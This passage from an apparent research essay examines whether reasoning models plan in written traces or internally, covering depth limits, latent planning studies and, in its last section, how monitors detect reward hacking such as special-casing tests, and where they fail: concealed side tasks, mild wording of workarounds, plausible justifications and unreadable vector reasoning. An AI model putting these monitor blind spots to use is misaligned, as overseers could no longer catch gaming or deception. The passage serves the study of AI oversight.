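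However, these models were trained differently from R1. A model trained to reproduce a log from another maze can't use the log's content, so it has to learn to find the route without it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and is rewarded when the answer is right, so text that helps can become more common. That text may or may not be readable or true. The maze results show that a meaningless trace can accompany good answers, but only experiments on a particular model can show whether its traces are meaningless. When Feng and colleagues edited traces by R1 and GPT-OSS, the content affected the answers.

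Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero's traces. They point out that only one token is added to the context between forward passes, and conclude that there is no hidden state in which a sudden insight could occur. This conclusion seems too quick, because each pass works from the whole text and a few added words can change what the network computes, as they apparently did when R1 identified the question as being about Python 3. The weaker objection, that the word "aha" does not prove an insight, is right.

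### Coding agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and multiple-choice questions, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. A coding agent has to gather some of what it needs as it works. It can't settle on a patch to a file it hasn't opened, so performative reasoning of the New World Order kind can't extend over a whole repair. Kambhampati and colleagues also explicitly exclude tool calls and their results from their sceptical case, because these have to be meaningful to the outside program.

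An agent could still settle individual decisions before it writes about them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning-trained models would call a tool. A probe predicted the choice very well before the first token of the trace, and its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise uses a probe on the prompt alone to predict whether a question needs a tool.

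Esakkiraja and colleagues then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite choice. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, and the models often justified the new choice in their traces. When a user asked to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume, the unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Qwen3-4B's decisions were easier to change when it wrote a trace than when it didn't, so its reasoning offered little protection. But the researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's state before the trace decides the outcome by itself.

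Choosing whether to call one tool is also a much smaller task than repairing a program. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on program repair in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They analysed 400 runs by four open-weight reasoning-trained models on SWE-bench Pro, all in mini-SWE-agent. They extracted every statement in the traces that they could check against the task or the original code, about 191 per run, and found that at least 9.6% were false. The models misunderstood the code more often than the instructions.

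False statements were nearly as common in successful runs, 96.7% of which contained at least one. Often the agent recovered, or its patch didn't depend on the mistake. Yet the researchers attributed 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to specific false claims. In one case the agent wrote in its trace that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two.

To test the link, they replayed runs with such a claim corrected just before the agent submitted its patch. In 89% of cases the agent then fixed the defect. Correcting all the claims behind a patch's defects turned only 11.7% of the failed tasks into successes, because many patches had other faults too. So in coding, what the trace contains can change what the agent does. The test also shows that the agents' own checking had missed errors they could easily repair once someone pointed them out. It doesn't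 quite show that the original mistake in the text caused the defect, because a last-minute correction also works as a hint from a reviewer.

The newer models in the study reasoned more per step and solved more tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens per step as DeepSeek-V3.2 and solved 64 of the 100 tasks instead of 43. Qwen3.8-27B wrote almost three times as many as Qwen3.6-27B and solved 61 instead of 44. This is consistent with search in traces replacing scaffolds, but the models also differ in many other ways, and only 18.5% of the reasoning tokens went into checkable claims about the task.

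Commercial agents are harder to study because their developers usually hide the full traces. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. Only 11.5% contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the recorded text was a summary rather than the full trace.

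Long coding tasks probably resemble the hard questions more than the easy ones. They take many dependent steps, so the agent can't just recall the answer, and its written reasoning is more likely to affect the result. Dead ends also have more time to accumulate, and an unsystematic search can miss more branches. A scaffold could still help with both problems by restoring a clean state and keeping a list of what the agent has tried. But a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent would miss by rereading its trace, and none of the mathematics experiments had that kind of feedback.

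Feng and colleagues' editing experiment would be the most useful one to repeat on coding agents. Researchers could find a point where the agent gave up on an approach, restore the files, and let it continue with and without the failed attempt in its context. They should include runs that ended well, and count how many continuations pass the hidden tests. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. The runs in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 70 steps, so eight continuations from the middle of a single run would take about 280 more steps, and the mathematics version of the experiment used 11,520 continuations.

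## Whether the planning happens in tokens or within a forward pass

Editing a trace can show that the text matters, but not how much planning the model did before writing it. A model that gains little from external search might be searching in its trace, or it might work out the next few steps inside the forward pass that produces each token. The design of current models limits how much they can plan within a forward pass. In experiments, models mostly plan much less than that limit allows, although they do form some short plans without writing them down.

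### How much a forward pass can do

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads the output of the layer below for the current token and earlier ones. Later passes can therefore reuse internal results from earlier passes, but information only moves up through the layers. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token, which the next pass reads as input. Without passing results back this way, the model can't carry out a chain of dependent steps longer than its layers allow, however long the text is. Korbak and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain why hard tasks should force models to think in text.

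Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. Counting layers would be a crude measure, because a layer can contain a lot of computation. They instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that can happen side by side count once:

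> depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

Here f is the function the network computes. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of stored answers. For a language model, the readable points are normally the tokens, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between them.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

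- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then sets the result to zero if it is negative. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

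The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs its 24 multiplications in only three rounds because those within a layer don't depend on each other.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T on the number of operations that can be chained in one forward pass, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations, but every written token allows another full pass. A trace of 1,000 tokens could contain a chain of about 11.5 million operations, with a readable token at least once every 11,662 operations.

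These operations are far smaller than the steps of a plan. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so the bound is about 190 operations per layer. If looking up one fact about the problem took one layer, a pass could fit dozens of lookups in a row. The bound doesn't show that any trained model uses this capacity, and the true depth may be lower.

A larger model isn't always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the depth. It gave 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The first model has only 28 layers, which may account for much of the difference.

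### Which tasks need the trace

A limit on depth matters only for tasks that need many steps in sequence. A network can add a long list of numbers quickly by adding many pairs at once, but other tasks don't divide up so easily. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach. A computation is shallow if the number of steps in sequence stays the same as the input grows, as in a single forward pass.

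The paper proves three theorems that apply to any transformer, regardless of its training. First, replacing the trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler, reduces accuracy to the ceiling or below. Second, if a model beats the ceiling, no shallow computation can write traces like the model's, even approximately. For instance, if a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the traces from any shallow imitation must differ from the model's by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Third, a shallow computation can read the answer from a completed trace, because the model does so in one pass.

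The main test can be pictured as rotating an object that has 60 possible orientations. The task is to work out its final orientation from a list of rotations applied in order, and a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Because the order matters, counting how often each rotation appears isn't enough. In an easier version, all the rotations are about a single axis, like those of a clock hand, so their order doesn't matter and a shallow computation can add them up.

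Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. Replacing this trace with filler or random text reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still did far worse without the trace. On lists of 32 rotations, they scored 71% to 80% with it and no more than 1.9% without it.

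The researchers also trained models to track the orientation internally. Every model eventually lost track, after about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The models tracked many more rotations than they had layers, perhaps because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in parallel.

Some of the results in this area depend on unproved conjectures:

| Result | Unproved assumption |
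|---|---|
| The depth bounds for Gemma 3 | None |
| The three theorems about traces | None |
| No shallow computation does noticeably better than guessing on long lists of rotations | NC¹ is not contained in TC⁰ |
| The same for odd and even counts, in a model whose numbers have a fixed precision | None |
| Planning in general is beyond very shallow circuits | Probably P ≠ NC |

The odd-and-even task asks whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose parts can count. NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input. He and colleagues use a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture that NC¹ isn't contained in TC⁰, and they listed the conjecture as open in September 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention only "widely believed conjectures" for the claim about planning. The usual one is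 that P ≠ NC, which roughly means that working in parallel can't greatly speed up every problem that a computer can solve efficiently in sequence.

The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, so they provide little evidence about how a large model handles a short problem. He et al. also gave lists of 4 to 16 rotations to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With its full trace, the largest model answered correctly for 62% of lists of 4 and 29% of lists of 8. Without a trace, or with filler in its place, no model was correct more than 3% of the time.

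That is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the models did equally badly without a trace on the clock-like version, which a shallow computation could solve perfectly. They probably failed because nobody had trained them to do the task internally, not because the architecture made it impossible. The mathematics results call for similar caution. Erasing the trace lowered the scores of four reasoning-trained models by between 52 and 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and two AIME contests, but the best score possible without a trace on those tasks is unknown. The drop is strong evidence that these models rely on their traces, but much weaker evidence that they have to.

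A further test suggests that the models can't produce the answers to hard problems long before they write them in their traces. The researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's traces on the 2024 AIME and made the model answer immediately. It was right on 13% of the problems after a quarter of the trace, 33% after half and 60% after three quarters. At each point, the answer had already appeared in the text for slightly more of the problems (16%, 38% and 68%). This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that on hard questions R1's internal state and its text approached the answer together.

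### The star-graph experiment

Keeping track of rotations takes many steps but involves no choice between routes. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested something closer to planning. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. Here is one with three branches of three nodes each:

```
        ┌── 2 ── 9 ── 4
   7 ───┼── 5 ── 1 ── 8
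        └── 3 ── 6 ── 10
```

The model doesn't see the drawing. It gets the connections in random order, along with the start and the target:

```
6 3, 9 2, 7 5, 1 8, 7 3, 4 9, 5 1, 2 7, 10 6
Start: 7   Target: 8
```

The model has to name the first node on the path from 7 to 8 without writing anything else. Node 7 is connected to 2, 5 and 3, and nothing about them shows which one leads to 8. The easiest method is to work backwards. Node 8 is connected to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 7, so the answer is 5. The researchers count this as three latent steps. Longer branches require more steps but don't make the task harder in any other way.

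Most of the models learned from problems of a single depth, with only the correct first node as feedback. The researchers counted a depth as reached if, for at least one number of branches, a model scored so well that guessing would produce the same result less than once in 100,000 tests.

| Model | Training or prompt | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
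| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled additional branches much better but gained only a few steps of depth. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in all) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes).

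### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

The small transformer had eight layers. Versions with 16 and 32 layers still failed at a depth of four, so a lack of layers can't explain the failure. In other experiments, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on both shallow and deep problems, and these models looked at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass. The architecture therefore allows much deeper planning than Xu's models learned.

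Xu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. Suppose that during training the network begins to trace the path back from 8 but gets only as far as 1. That doesn't help it choose between 2, 5 and 3, so it still guesses and is right a third of the time. Because the partial trace hasn't improved the answer, training does little to strengthen it. The network has to trace the whole chain before its answers improve, and this becomes less likely as the chain gets longer.

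Training on a mixture of depths removes most of this difficulty. The network learns to trace short branches first, and each deeper problem then requires just one more repetition of something it can already do. Without the easier problems, models soon learned to name some neighbour of the start, then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or never got beyond guessing.

Models could apply the strategy at greater depths than those at which they could discover it. Models trained only on problems of depth five did better than chance at depths up to eight, while those trained directly on depth six, seven or eight stayed at chance. One passage of the paper implies that GPT-4o reached depth nine. When models failed on problems deeper than those in training, they often chose a node on the right branch but not the one next to the start, as if they had used the correct method but run out of steps. Such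 choices made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on these problems.

In a final comparison, the researchers taught models to write the path backwards, such as "8 1 5", before answering. After about 20 training updates, all the Qwen models solved problems of depth 20 almost perfectly. The small transformer also improved a lot but failed completely on some of the graphs with more branches.

This comparison let the models write down intermediate results and also trained them on the right strategy. To separate the two effects, the researchers gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training until it gave only the answer. On graphs with two branches, it kept its perfect accuracy at depth six, twice the depth it had reached without being shown the strategy. On graphs with more branches, it still got no further than depth three. Part of the benefit of writing therefore came from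 instruction in the strategy, which a model can also carry out without writing, but only within narrow limits.

Xu and colleagues conclude that current models fundamentally need to write out complex plans. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems and may work like Saparov's mixture. A model could therefore be capable of much deeper latent planning than the star graphs suggest when it has practised a task at every level of difficulty. An unfamiliar task with feedback only on the final result is closer to Xu's conditions.

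The exact depths also call for caution. OpenAI's service allowed fine-tuning of GPT-4o but not GPT-5.4, and the researchers used only 100 training examples for GPT-4o, compared with 2,000 or more for the Qwen models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and stronger models may get further. The task is also easier than most searches in one respect. Only one path leads back from the target, so a model that works backwards never has to compare alternatives, whereas in the Game of 24 it would have to consider many combinations of numbers.

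### Rhymes as evidence of latent planning

The clearest evidence that models plan without writing the plan out comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "starving rabbit".

To check how Claude chose rhymes, the researchers trained an additional network to break its activations down into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Features for possible rhyming words were often active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed the planned word's feature and strengthened another word's, Claude often ended the line with the new word and changed the words leading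 up to it. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the replacement worked in 70% of 25 poems, and features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems the researchers investigated.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and also causes it to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a model that always counts 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning.

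Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The continuation is "an accountant", so a model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over the more common "a". Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying their activations by five where the model had failed made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features had no such effect.

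Smaller models also had some of these features, which suggests that the ability develops gradually. In another test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained but didn't use the number early enough to choose the right verb, so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The models Hanna and Ameisen tested on rhyming couplets did plan ahead, but only by a word or two. On 985 couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. But the rest of the second line didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed that line's last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it found one just as often after the original line as after the altered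 one. The models mostly wrote the second line first and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line as they neared the end. In a few couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text information about a coming rhyme word sits, using Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families, these probes did clearly better than probes using the activations at the first word of the second line.

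The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. For example, one prompt ended its first line with "fright" and another with "fear". They copied activations from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". Copying the activations at the last word often produced such a rhyme, as in "and hoped that someone would appear". Copying those at the line break had almost no effect except in Gemma 3 27B, where it changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five of that model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of this effect.

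So most of the models had rhyme information at the line break but didn't depend on it there. Even the result for Gemma is fairly limited, because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts and showed that the model passes on a rhyme sound, not that it chooses a word and builds a sentence towards it.

Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, strengthening the feature for "around" raised the chance of that word from almost zero to 46%, but only when done at the last token before the rhyme. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, interventions at the line break have no effect in these models. At the last token, the rhyme is the next word, so influencing it there doesn't show planning.

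Rhyming is also an undemanding test of planning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can rhyme well enough with limited planning, which much simpler poetry programs have shown. Retaining one word for a whole line takes memory over a distance, but few dependent steps. The Anthropic result doesn't conflict with *The Depth Ceiling*, because a model can prepare for a word eight tokens away and still fail to work through eight dependent steps.

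### What this implies for search gains

A small search gain doesn't show where the planning happens. If a coding agent opens the right file on its first attempt, a tree search over files would add nothing, whether the agent had compared the files in its trace, looked ahead within a forward pass or simply recognised a familiar kind of bug. Even comparing the search gain with the trace on and off wouldn't distinguish looking ahead within a forward pass from recognising the bug.

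Long, unfamiliar plans are more likely to be worked out in tokens than within a forward pass. Models that learned through training to take at most five steps silently handled twenty when they wrote the steps out, and reasoning-trained models lost most of their accuracy on competition mathematics when their traces were erased. A Sudoku with 50 empty cells is well beyond any silent lookahead measured on a new task. The Game of 24 takes only three equations, so a strong model might solve some puzzles silently, though the number of combinations could still be too large.

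Practice can greatly increase how much a model can do within a forward pass. Schultz and colleagues' chess model already played well without a search tree. It may have looked ahead internally, as Ma and Rui note another chess network does, or it may have learned to recognise good positions so well that it needed to look ahead less. A coding model that has seen thousands of similar bugs could have the same advantage.

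A long task may not require a long plan. A coding agent may take dozens of steps, but it gets new information after each one and can decide again, so looking two or three steps ahead might be enough for much of the work. The agent could then do well with short traces and little external search, even if it never worked out a deep plan, either in tokens or within a forward pass. A better test of deep planning would be to have the agent design a large change to several connected files before running any of the code, because the early choices depend on many later ones.

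Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might strengthen latent planning as well as written planning. During ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" as input for its next prediction, so a poor plan does little harm to later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor planning can ruin the rest of the answer. They didn't test this, and their models were too small to show what happens in the strongest current ones.

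### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

The argument from architecture depends on models thinking in tokens, but a method called Coconut removes that requirement. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains that a model normally turns the output of its last layer into one token, and the next pass begins with that token. With Coconut, instead of choosing a token, the model feeds the output back in directly as a vector (a long list of numbers), and it can do this many times before it writes any words. In principle, one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model could explore branches in parallel that it would have to explore one at a time in written text.

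If people can't read the vectors, opaque serial depth grows with the number of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give its order of growth as

> L · N · (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, N the number of reasoning steps, T the length of the context and D the size of the vectors. For an ordinary transformer, the factor N is absent because a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B reasoned in 1,000 vectors, its longest unreadable chain could grow from fewer than 12,000 operations to more than 11 million. Other designs raise the depth too. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one token to the next, adds some depth with every token. A model that stores unreadable notes in a permanent memory and keeps revising them has no fixed limit at all.

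Long problems would still take many sequential steps if models reasoned in vectors instead of text. He and colleagues show that their theorems also hold for vectors, so a task that needs more written steps as it grows also needs more vector steps. One vector can carry more information than one token, which may reduce the number of steps. But a model would no longer have to write out a long plan, so a small search gain could come from a deep search that leaves no text to read.

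Coconut's training might also get around the difficulty described in *The Depth Ceiling*. It starts with written reasoning and replaces it with vectors in stages, so the model doesn't have to discover the strategy without written steps. This resembles the experiment in which the small transformer gradually stopped writing its steps, except that the vectors also provide the extra forward passes the small transformer lacked.

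So far, such models have shown little sign of searching well. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions, replaced parts of the written explanation with vectors, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model didn't choose the best move any more often. Replacing the vectors with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no measurable difference. Removing them hurt performance slightly, and only setting them to zero made the model collapse. The same was true before reinforcement learning, so the vectors' content apparently had no role in choosing moves.

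A model that breaks the rules in four moves out of ten probably has little planning to detect, so the result may not apply to stronger systems. It is still a useful contrast to Schultz and colleagues' chess model, which played better as it wrote out larger trees. Kshirsagar also cites two groups that found no significant improvement from reinforcement learning on models that reason silently. One group's plausible explanation is that the usual training method works by making good tokens more likely, and silent reasoning has no tokens to adjust.

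## What a monitor can see when search is in the reasoning trace

A monitor is a person, or more often another model, that checks an AI system's work and flags possible misbehaviour. When the system has searched through several options, it helps to know which ones it considered and why it chose as it did. How much a monitor can learn about this depends on where the search ran.

### One choice, three records

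Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that turns durations such as "1h30m" into minutes. The agent can see six tests, and the function fails some of them. The agent could properly fix the function by rewriting the parser, the part that reads the text. Or it could special-case the tests by storing the six expected answers and returning those, which would pass every visible test but still fail on other inputs.

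If a scaffold runs the search, its log might look like this (the example is invented):

```
Candidate A: rewrite the parser           5 of 6 tests passed   score 0.83
Candidate B: return six stored answers    6 of 6 tests passed   score 1.00
Rule: take the highest score              chosen: B
```

The log records the actual reason for the choice, because the code only compared these two scores. Anyone can reapply the rule and get the same result. Zhao and colleagues' tree search made the same kind of choice when it selected stored answers over a working compiler.

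Even so, the log covers only the choice between candidates. It doesn't show why the model proposed these two or which other options it thought of but didn't propose. If the evaluator is a language model, as in SWE-Search, the reasons it writes for its scores are also model text and may not be accurate.

If the model searches in its reasoning trace, the record might be this:

> The parser fails on "90m" because it expects hours first. I could rewrite it, but other code may depend on it. The tests only use six inputs, so a table of those would pass. I'll do that.

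This trace is as informative as the log if it is accurate. But no code forces the patch to follow from the text. The model may have settled on the table before it wrote the first sentence, as in the performative reasoning that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. The worry about other code may be an excuse. The same patch could follow a trace that contains only "I'll put the common formats in a table to keep the parser simple", which mentions neither the tests nor the rewrite.

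Finally, the model might write the table immediately. A monitor that reads the patch may well notice the stored answers, but no text shows whether the model considered a rewrite. Only the activations could show that, and reading them requires access to the network and a tool such as a probe.

| Where the search runs | What it leaves | Rejected options | Link between record and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
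| Scaffold | Log of candidates and scores | Every candidate the model proposed | Enforced by code |
| Reasoning trace | Prose | Those the model wrote down | Likely on hard tasks, never guaranteed |
| Forward pass | Activations | None in words | Activations cause the choice but are hard to interpret |

### Why hard tasks should leave readable text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and other researchers at many AI companies and institutes, is the source of the optimistic view of trace monitoring. It gives two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write out its reasoning because a single forward pass has limited depth, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

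They combine the first reason with the observation that models learn from human text, so they mostly use words in their traces the way people do. They call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers have to use the trace as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

Training also helps the monitor when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model isn't penalized for describing a shortcut in its trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that traces can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces.

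How much a monitor can see in the trace depends on how much planning the task takes. In the special-casing example, storing six answers takes almost no planning, and GPT-5.4 could already work through seven dependent steps without writing them out in *The Depth Ceiling*. A monitor can catch such a shortcut in the trace only if the model happens to mention it. Planting a flaw that spans several files and survives code review would take much more planning, so some of the work would probably have to appear in text.

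Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their property implies only that some reasoning appears in the trace, and that the incriminating part may be missing even on a hard task. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also note that future models may reason more in their activations, drift from ordinary language or use a different architecture.

A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the argument about hard tasks. The researchers gave the model a software task and told it to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem while working on it. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that read both its trace and its actions detected this every time.

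The monitor had a known target, irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to look for than misbehaviour of an unknown kind. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a critical commentary on the system card, adds that a task can require written reasoning without requiring the agent to write anything incriminating. In the coding example, most of what an agent needs to write down about the parser would look the same whether or not it meant to fix the function.

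### What traces add to actions

A trace is useful to a monitor only if it reveals something that the agent's actions don't. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 by having a separate model look for reward hacking in agentic coding tasks, with and without access to the agent's reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the monitor caught substantially more hacks when it could read the traces, and that a weaker general-purpose model could successfully monitor a stronger reasoning model. The experiment showed this advantage only for the models and hacks it tested.

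The possible advantage of reading the trace depends on how many hacks are already visible in the agent's actions. In the coding tasks studied in *A False Average* (2026), the agent's commands revealed about 77% of hacks. A monitor that saw only actions missed the other 23%, for which the useful evidence was in the trace. Such a monitor would probably catch the stored answers in the duration example, but it might miss a deliberately poor attempt at the parser, which could look exactly like an honest mistake.

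Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published a broader set of evaluations in 2025, and OpenAI now uses it on new models. One model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
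- In process tests, a problem has only a few valid solution paths, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest programs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

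For the Astra system card, OpenAI compared three versions of a GPT-5.6 Sol monitor. One received only traces, one received only actions and outputs, and one received both. The two with traces did substantially better than the one without, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. Both results agree with Guan and colleagues' earlier findings.

But Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap was smaller for longer traces. The monitor that saw both traces and actions also did worse on Astra. The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though on some tasks this was because it raised false alarms about Sol, not because Astra's actions revealed more.

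One of the evaluations, Impossible Coding Tasks, closely resembles the duration example. Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularization. Astra scored lower on this evaluation even when the researchers compared short traces of equal length. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the monitor's threshold for treating behavior as suspicious, and partly to Astra's milder wording. It doesn't regard that wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

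Reading the reasoning trace can make a monitor miss more violations. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security task. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the action log and 51% when it also read the full trace. Perhaps the trace contained a plausible justification that the monitor accepted. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

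That result is hard to weigh because OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of cases or explain the decline. Without a false-alarm rate, it is also unclear whether the monitor became less discerning or just more lenient. Still, the result conflicts with the assumption that giving a monitor more text can only help. A scaffold's log is less likely to mislead a monitor in this way, since a column of scores contains no argument for accepting the choice.

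### When the reasoning leaves no text

If models come to reason in vectors, as with Coconut, a monitor will have no written trace to read. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Some versions answered directly, some wrote out their reasoning, and some reasoned in a few vectors, using either the CODI or the SIM-CoT method.

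The monitor had to detect whether the model had relied on a hint. The researchers asked each question with and without a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint if the sentence changed its answer to the suggested one. The suggestion was always correct. If it had been wrong, the monitor could nearly always have detected reliance just by checking whether the model's answer matched it.

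The original models didn't rely on hints consistently, so the researchers trained them to do so. After this training, for example, the CODI model solved 54% of grade-school mathematics problems without a hint and 95% with one.

The monitors included language models trained to read the available text and probes trained on the activations at the answer. The table gives their AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. (The figures come from adding the published changes back to the scores on new datasets, so they may be off by 0.01.)

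| How the model reasons | What the monitor reads | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | Trace and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| In writing | Activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| In vectors (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| In vectors (CODI) | Vectors translated into words | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| In vectors (CODI) | Activations | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| No separate reasoning | Answer only | 0.87 | 0.71 |
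| No separate reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.94 |

On mathematics, reading the trace worked about as well as probing the activations. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On the common-sense questions, the trace hardly helped, because several lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The model could write a plausible argument for the hinted option, and only 26% of these traces failed to mention the option it chose. Swapping in unrelated traces to create a mismatch raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

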